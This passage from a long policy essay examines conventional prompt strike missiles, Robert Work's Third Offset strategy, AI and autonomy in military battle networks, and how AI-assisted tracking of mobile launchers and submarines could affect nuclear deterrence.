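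The cube-root rule covers only air blast. A buried bunker may survive a near miss but fail if a weapon penetrates it. In 1995 the Air Force fired a long-range missile with a pointed nose and no explosive at a granite slab. It reportedly penetrated 30 feet, deeper than any American weapon of the time. The impact also adds energy. At 14,000 feet per second, a speed quoted for a reentry vehicle, each pound of the vehicle carries about twice the energy of a pound of TNT. A half-ton vehicle would add the energy of roughly a ton of TNT, which would matter a great deal in a direct hit but is tiny beside 100,000 tons.

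Accuracy also doesn't help if a mobile launcher has moved. The Air Force wanted its glider to receive new target information in flight, which requires tracking the launcher the whole time, and AI may eventually make that tracking better. Cost is another limit, because a country that can build only a few missiles a year at $67 million each will not use them on hundreds of ordinary targets.

### "Niche" weapons

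The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2018) states that the weapons "would not substitute for nuclear weapons, but would supplement U.S. conventional capabilities". The Service repeated this in 2021. It described a "niche" role, in which the United States would use a small number of missiles against select, critical targets.

As vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Cartwright told reporters that converting some long-range missiles to carry conventional warheads would reduce the number of nuclear weapons the country needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also thought the converted missiles would deter better, since a president would be readier to use them. General Kevin Chilton, a later head of Strategic Command, replied in effect that readiness was not enough, because a conventional missile was not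 a weapon that "engenders fear, compared to the threat of a nuclear strike". Chilton wanted it as "an additional arrow in the quiver", for threats against which a nuclear weapon would be too drastic to be believable.

Chilton was right about deterring a nuclear-armed state, but the point is weaker for a single target. If the aim is to stop a radar from working, the operators' fear is irrelevant, and a planner could in principle take the nuclear warhead off that radar. The stronger reason to doubt substitution is that most of the proposed uses had never been nuclear roles. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, drew up five cases for a very fast strike:

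- a major rival that had destroyed an American satellite
- nuclear material that terrorists had shipped to a neutral country
- a small package of weapons of mass destruction in the countryside of a neutral country
- a meeting of terrorist leaders, also in a neutral country
- a rogue state threatening an American ally with a nuclear weapon

Only the last is clearly a job for which the United States keeps nuclear weapons. A president seems very unlikely to fire one at a terrorist meeting in a neutral country, so a conventional missile that could hit the meeting would fill a gap in conventional forces without changing the nuclear plan.

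Supporters and critics of the weapons both expected them to do little to replace nuclear ones. Bunn and Manzo (2011), of the National Defense University, considered them valuable for fleeting or hard-to-reach targets but thought a small number "would not significantly affect the size" of the deployed nuclear arsenal. Ford (2010), in *Conventional 'Replacement' of Nuclear Weapons?*, also valued the technology but doubted it would reduce reliance on nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Conventional Prompt Strike* (2012) called the program an old and bad idea, but allowed that the missiles might substitute against some targets where "nuclear weapons are inappropriate". Nuclear weapons were hardly a real option against those targets to begin with.

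The Congressional Research Service accepts that the missiles could make nuclear use less likely even if they supplement nuclear weapons rather than replace them. Critics answer that no president has ever had to choose between using a nuclear weapon and doing nothing, because bombers and cruise missiles have always been available, even if they took hours or days to arrive. The new missile's advantages over them are that it arrives sooner and has a better chance of getting past air defenses.

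How much that time matters depends on the case. The physicist James Acton centered his assessment for the Carnegie Endowment on this question. Acton (2013) called military utility "a natural starting point" for debate about the weapons, and his longer study of the same year, *Silver Bullet?*, works through scenarios with different requirements for speed. A missile that takes an hour may be too slow for a target that appears briefly, in which case a drone or aircraft already circling nearby would do better. An opponent might also detect the launch and move the target. Speed also doesn't help without intelligence good enough to justify a sudden attack, which most analysts thought the United States lacked. Acton's approach seems right to methodical skeptics and supporters alike, because it involves checking whether a slower weapon would fail against each target.

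Spending on conventional prompt strike weapons rose sharply only after officials had stopped presenting them as a way to reduce the need for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon requested $181 million for prompt global strike in fiscal year 2017 and $3.2 billion for the services' hypersonic programs in 2021. The first Trump administration, which made most of the requests over that period, did not link them to reliance on nuclear weapons.

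### Mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one

The fear that stopped the conventional Trident, that another country would mistake it for a nuclear attack, applies in some degree to every long-range missile. A country that detects a launch cannot tell whether the warhead is nuclear. Many likely targets lie south of Russia and China, so a missile fired over the North Pole might seem for many minutes to be heading for one of those two countries, and its leaders would have little time to decide whether to fire back.

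The Pentagon suggested several ways to keep Russia from mistaking a conventional launch for a nuclear one. It could base the missiles far from nuclear ones, for instance on the California coast, and let Russian inspectors look at them. It could warn Moscow before a launch or use a dedicated hotline. Cartwright thought observers would also be able to identify a glider because it would fly lower than a nuclear ballistic missile. The National Academies, reviewing the question for Congress in 2008, did not think the risk of a mistake was a reason to abandon the program. They pointed out that Russia had tracked hundreds of American launches and could work out where a ballistic missile was going.

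Because gliders can steer, an observer who correctly concludes that one is not a ballistic missile may still not know where it will land. The National Academies acknowledged this and added that there was no "bright line" between nuclear and conventional systems at long range. There may also be no time to warn Moscow before a launch, since the case for these missiles is that a war may start suddenly. The Congressional Research Service concluded that measures such as advance warning could reduce the risk of a launch being mistaken for a nuclear attack but probably not eliminate it.

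The move to shorter ranges has made conventional missiles easier to tell from nuclear ones, since a missile launched from a destroyer in the Pacific does not look like one launched from a silo in Montana. But current nuclear plans could undo some of this progress. Separate basing works only if opponents know which launchers are conventional, while Correll hopes to leave them unsure. If the United States fields the ground-launched nuclear weapon that senators want, it may be harder to show that Dark Eagle is conventional.

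### Russian and Chinese fears for their nuclear forces

Even a missile that everyone recognizes as conventional could threaten a nuclear arsenal. Russian officials argued that large numbers of accurate conventional missiles might let the United States destroy Russian nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons first, which could make an American attack more likely. Chinese officials have raised similar concerns. Both governments see missile defense as part of the same threat, because it could intercept Russian or Chinese missiles that survived an American attack and were launched in response.

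The Obama administration answered that it did not plan to aim the weapons at Russia and would not build enough to endanger Russia's deterrent. Its 2010 review described them as useful against "time-urgent regional threats", which suggested North Korea or Iran. Later officials have not kept to that stated purpose. In 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief under Trump, justified hypersonic weapons by pointing to Russian and Chinese programs. He said that without them, the United States could respond to a Chinese attack on its Pacific bases and carriers only by backing down or using nuclear weapons. According to TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*, Lozano has since said that Dark Eagle can hit mainland China from Guam and Moscow from London.

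The promise about numbers has held up better. A few dozen missiles, or even 272, with warheads for soft and medium-hard targets could not disarm Russia. They would be more dangerous to radars, command posts and parked mobile launchers. China has fewer nuclear weapons to lose, and its planners also have to consider what the United States might build later. American assurances about intentions are of little help in judging that.

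### How New START counted conventional warheads

During the New START negotiations, Russia tried to ban conventional warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The United States refused but agreed to count them toward the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, just like nuclear ones, and to count the missiles carrying them toward the limit on delivery vehicles. American officials accepted this because inspectors would have found it nearly impossible to tell conventionally armed missiles from nuclear ones.

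The rule covered land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometers and submarine-launched ones with a range above 600 kilometers, provided they followed a ballistic path for most of the flight. If the Navy had deployed its 96 conventional Trident warheads, they would have taken up about 6 percent of the American allowance. Once at the limit, the United States would have had to remove one nuclear warhead for every conventional one it added, whether or not the conventional warhead could do the nuclear one's job. Defense Secretary Robert Gates assured senators that the number of conventional warheads would be too small to weaken the nuclear deterrent.

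Boost-glide weapons did not count toward the treaty's limits because most of their flight is not ballistic. Russia could have raised them in the treaty's consultative commission as a new kind of strategic arm, but the United States would not have had to delay deployment during the talks. Now that the treaty has expired, no limit applies to either kind.

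## The Third Offset: AI and autonomy to deter conventional war

The Third Offset aimed to make American conventional forces as a whole strong enough to discourage Russia or China from starting a war. This was a larger aim than that of prompt strike, whose few dozen missiles could destroy some important targets but could not stop an invading army. Robert Work, a former Marine officer who served as deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, led the effort. He described it as the third time since the Second World War that the United States had used technology to offset a rival's advantages. The country had relied on nuclear weapons the first time and on precise conventional weapons the second, so his history includes a claim that conventional weapons had already taken over a nuclear role once.

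### From battlefield nuclear weapons to guided ones

In the early 1950s, President Eisenhower estimated that the United States and its allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones, according to Work and Palomeros (2015) in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. Eisenhower thought an army that size was unaffordable and relied on nuclear weapons instead, including some small enough for a battalion to fire. The United States planned to escalate to nuclear war if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces, as the Atlantic Council notes, and it stationed the weapons in Western Europe to make the threat convincing.

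Work cites a change in Soviet generals' plans as evidence that this policy succeeded. They prepared to attack in successive waves, break through at one point and rush a force deep behind NATO's lines, where NATO would hesitate to use nuclear weapons. The change shows that the generals took the weapons seriously, but not that they would have invaded without them. Their new plan also made the weapons less useful to NATO.

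By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range nuclear weapons. This made the American nuclear threat much less credible, because using a small nuclear weapon in Germany might lead to the destruction of American cities. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015) describes a Pentagon study, begun in 1973, that offered two options. The United States could make nuclear weapons easier to use, for example with neutron bombs, or develop conventional weapons with "near-zero miss". According to Work, the country's leaders chose the conventional option because they thought the nuclear one was too likely to lead to escalation.

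The result was Assault Breaker, a project in which airborne radar would find Soviet tank columns far behind the front and missiles would scatter guided anti-tank munitions over them. In 1979 the Soviet military played a war game to see what would happen if NATO had such a system. Work told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that the game suggested NATO could break up an invasion without nuclear weapons before Soviet forces broke through. The United States ran a successful test in 1982, and in 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, said that guided conventional weapons could have roughly the same battlefield effects as tactical nuclear ones.

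Ogarkov's statement is good evidence of how effective these weapons were, because it came from the opponent. But he was pressing his own government to spend more on them, and he was talking about destroying massed armor, which is only one use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

The history of the nuclear weapons fits the claim of replacement less well. The Reagan administration ordered the production of neutron warheads in 1981, and NATO began to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe in 1983. The United States gave up most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons only as the Cold War ended. New Paradigms Forum's *Requirements and Challenges for U.S. Theater Nuclear Capabilities* attributes this to a belief that the end of the rivalry had made them irrelevant. Precision weapons may have made the decision easier, but they supplemented NATO's tactical nuclear weapons rather than replacing them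 while the Soviet army still threatened Western Europe.

### How Russia and China caught up

A "battle network," as Work called it, has four parts: sensors to find the enemy, a command system for deciding what to do, weapons to carry out the decision, and supply and repair to keep everything running. Britain had one in 1940, when radar stations and observers reported German bombers to underground command posts, which sent fighters to meet them. The United States innovated in the 1970s and 1980s by connecting such a network to guided weapons, and for about 25 years no rival could match the combination.

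Work believed that this period was ending. He gave three reasons in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason 2017). Most American forces are based at home, so an attacker in Europe or Asia would start with an advantage in time and numbers. Russia and China had very nearly matched American battle networks. They had also spent heavily on ways to disable those networks through cyberattack, jamming and attacks on satellites.

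He was not consistent about how far they had come. In October 2016 he said that they were "approaching parity" (European-Security's *Deputy Secretary*, 2016), and five weeks later that they had reached it. In 2018 he told Manea that they had reached it at least near their own borders. Even parity limited to those areas is a serious problem for the United States, because the allies it has promised to defend are there too.

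Eastern Ukraine gave him an early example. Ukrainian commanders told American officers that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they turned on a radio, and that Russian jamming brought down their drones. A war over Taiwan would be harder, because China could fire missiles at the airfields and aircraft carriers that American air power depends on.

### Five uses of AI and autonomy

The Defense Science Board told Work that the most important thing he could do was to put AI and autonomy into American battle networks. Its members said they could not prove that the technology had reached a turning point, but all of them believed it. Work divided the effort into five components, and in his December 2015 speech he illustrated each with something that already existed or was in development:

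- Learning machines would handle tasks too fast for people. Israel's Iron Dome already works out which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and lets them fall.
- In human-machine collaboration, a computer helps a person decide. The F-35 fighter combines data from all around the aircraft and displays it inside the pilot's helmet.
- Assisted human operations would give individual soldiers access to the network, for instance through wearable electronics and head-up displays.
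- In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together, as the Army's Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.
- Autonomous weapons would keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without GPS.

A learning network would connect all five. Work imagined seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new. A computer on the network suggests a response, the commander approves it, and the next seven missiles fly with changed software. Work acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could perfect or protect such a network. He wanted humans to make every decision to use lethal force, and accepted automatic action only where speed was critical, as in missile defense, electronic warfare and cyber defense.

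Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the strategy in fiscal year 2017 and $18 billion over five years, including more than $6 billion for classified work. The first-year request was about 5 percent of the roughly $70 billion that Work said the Pentagon spent annually on research and development. The five-year total is less than half of what the Navy now expects its prompt strike missiles to cost over their lifetime. Federal News Network noted a tendency to call anything high-tech part of the Third Offset, which made the effort look larger than it was.

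Work called these "modest investments" and warned that the US advantage might last only five years, according to USNI News (2016). Private companies were developing most of the technology, so rivals could obtain it too. A lead that short is a poor reason to retire a nuclear weapon, because the lead might disappear before the United States could build a replacement warhead.

### Where nuclear weapons fit in Work's framework

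In a talk recorded in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work divided the prevention of great-power war into three parts. Strategic deterrence covers nuclear weapons of every range and cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure, and he said the United States needed "at least strategic parity" in this area. The Third Offset addressed only conventional deterrence, which aims to prevent a conventional war with a nuclear-armed power. The remaining part is managing everyday competition short of war. Work connected conventional to strategic deterrence through "escalation control", which means keeping a conventional war from becoming a nuclear one.

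Like Clinton and Obama, he tied the size of the American nuclear arsenal to Russia's. Because he required parity, better American drones would not be grounds for a smaller arsenal. A year earlier, Work had said that preventing great-power war required a secure nuclear arsenal for as long as such weapons exist, "coupled with strong conventional deterrent capabilities".

Work wanted a clear American lead in conventional forces, because he thought nothing less would reliably deter an attack. He told Manea that strategic deterrence assumes mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, so a moderate lead in warheads is worth little. In a conventional war, however, an attacker with equal weapons who fights close to home and chooses the moment has a reasonable chance of winning.

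Eisenhower had used tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion. Work grouped them with strategic weapons and left that job to conventional forces. American planners had mostly made this substitution by the 1990s, when they faced no conventional opponent of comparable strength, and the Third Offset was an attempt to keep it from being reversed. If Russia or China could win a conventional war near its own borders, a future president might have to rely on nuclear weapons as Eisenhower had. The framework did not remove any threat from the list in declared policy or any warhead from a war plan.

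Work expected the strategy to make nuclear use less likely, and told Eliason that it was "designed primarily" to prevent a nuclear confrontation with China or Russia. The losing side in a conventional war might escalate to nuclear weapons, and deterring the war would remove that risk. Conventional weapons would therefore supplement nuclear ones.

Escalation control was the least developed part of the Third Offset, and two critics focused on it. Elbridge Colby, who now leads the 2026 nuclear review, was at a think tank when he warned of a nuclear "blind spot". In *Nuclear Weapons in the Third Offset Strategy*, Colby (2015) wanted the Pentagon to plan from the start to deter an opponent's nuclear use and, if necessary, respond to it. *Reframing the Third Offset as a 21st-Century Model for Deterrence*, in War on the Rocks, argues that a purely conventional deterrent suits medium-sized states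 without nuclear weapons better than great powers that can escalate. This is slightly unfair to Work, who said plainly that nuclear deterrence had to be in place first. But he planned in much more detail for winning the conventional war than for what a defeated nuclear power might do next.

### Greg Grant's account of what survived

Greg Grant, who helped Work develop the strategy as his special assistant, thinks critics mistook its purpose. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea 2025), he called it "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy". After more than a decade of fighting insurgents and terrorists, the Pentagon had stopped measuring itself against a great power, and Work wanted it to start again. This helps explain why the Third Offset offered so little on escalation. It set priorities for research and spending, and left others to work out how to end a war.

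By that standard, the Third Offset did fairly well. Grant traces the first Trump administration's 2018 defense strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia, directly to Work's efforts. Two programs continue the Third Offset's technical work. Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in surveillance imagery, began as a way to show troops what AI could do for them. The Air Force is building Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly with crewed fighters to extend their reach and absorb enemy fire.

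The Pentagon was slower to accept Work's case for large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. Work thought hypersonic missiles were impressive but too expensive to buy in quantity, and their price and production rate have since confirmed this. Grant, who has spent two years visiting frontline units in Ukraine, says the war there is now changing minds. He reports that drones and the mines they drop account for 90 percent of destroyed vehicles. Neither side can gather a large force near the front without drones finding and striking it within minutes.

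If this holds elsewhere, it is probably the best recent evidence that conventional weapons can stop an armored invasion, which NATO once planned to do with battlefield nuclear weapons. It applies less directly to Taiwan, where the attacker would come by sea and most of the defenders' reinforcements would have to cross an ocean.

### The defender's threshold and the attacker's

The nuclear threshold is the point in a war at which a government would use nuclear weapons. A strong conventional defense raises the defender's threshold, and Colby bases his case for denial on this effect. The Soviet war game of 1979 also suggested this effect.

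The same defense can make an attacker that cannot win without nuclear weapons more willing to use them, much as the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces led Eisenhower to rely on nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, sees this danger with Russia, which has about ten times as many shorter-range nuclear weapons as NATO. It argues that if Moscow were losing a conventional war, it may think it could escalate to the edge of nuclear use at acceptable risk.

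Heritage also warns that rivals might attack early, before an American-led coalition becomes too strong. The years when the United States is building up its conventional forces could then be more dangerous than those before or after.

However, rivals have not always used nuclear weapons to compensate for American conventional strength. Work accepted that every offset provokes a reaction, but the reaction he described to American precision weapons was largely conventional, with Russia and China building their own guided missiles and battle networks. A country that can afford to match American conventional forces has less need to rely on nuclear weapons, so the argument fits a declining Russia better than a rising China. China's nuclear arsenal has also grown, but American conventional strength is only one possible reason.

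The war in Ukraine also counts against the strongest version of the argument, because Russia did not use a nuclear weapon even after its invasion stalled. It is an imperfect test, since Ukraine could not threaten the survival of the Russian state and NATO's armies stayed out. A defeat by American forces might frighten Moscow or Beijing much more.

The way the United States fights would therefore matter as much as its military effectiveness. Stopping an invasion fleet at sea would deny China a victory, while bombing the mainland could also make China's leaders fear for their government or nuclear forces. Grant recalls that the Air Force wanted to fight its way into Chinese airspace, while Work's team looked for ways to make China's defenses irrelevant. The team's approach seems less likely to provoke nuclear use, although it would still involve sinking a Chinese fleet.

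According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the United States, Russia and China were all seeking "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars by September 2026. The United States is thus returning to the option that, by Work's account, its leaders rejected in the 1970s.

### AI and the search for hidden missiles

AI may also affect the nuclear balance directly. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if some of its weapons survive, and Russia and China protect many of theirs by moving them on trucks or hiding them in submarines. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez that a first strike is suicidal as long as the victim can inflict unacceptable damage in return. To prevent retaliation by destroying the whole arsenal, an attacker would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher.

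AI could help with the search by sorting through far more satellite images, radar returns and underwater sounds than human analysts can. Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a system able to find missile submarines reliably could make a country less confident that it can retaliate. Work wanted to find tanks, ships and conventional missiles, but a sensor network that can track a truck carrying a conventional missile can probably also track one carrying a nuclear missile.

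Finding the weapons would not be enough. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads, and China launched the remaining 31. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a personal blog post by pimpale. If it fired all 44, about 11 warheads would still get through. Destroying 95 percent of Russia's roughly 4,000 warheads would leave 200, far more than the interceptors could stop. The post argues that AI could eventually change this by making defenses cheap enough to field thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

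AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* likewise describes a disarming strike as nearly impossible today, but argues that AI-assisted research could change that by the mid-2030s. Fear of such a strike could affect how nuclear powers behave before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as such strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power will move toward hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

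A conventional war would make this worse. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, according to the blog post, so tracking matters mainly after they go on alert and disperse the launchers. They would probably do that during a war, when American sensors would be searching hardest for conventional targets. Chinese commanders who saw the United States destroying missile trucks might not know whether it would attack their nuclear launchers too.

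Work's framework assumed that each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A battle network good enough to make Moscow or Beijing doubt that they could retaliate would strengthen conventional deterrence but weaken strategic deterrence. Work also expected rivals to copy American advances within a few years, so American submarines could eventually become easier to find too.
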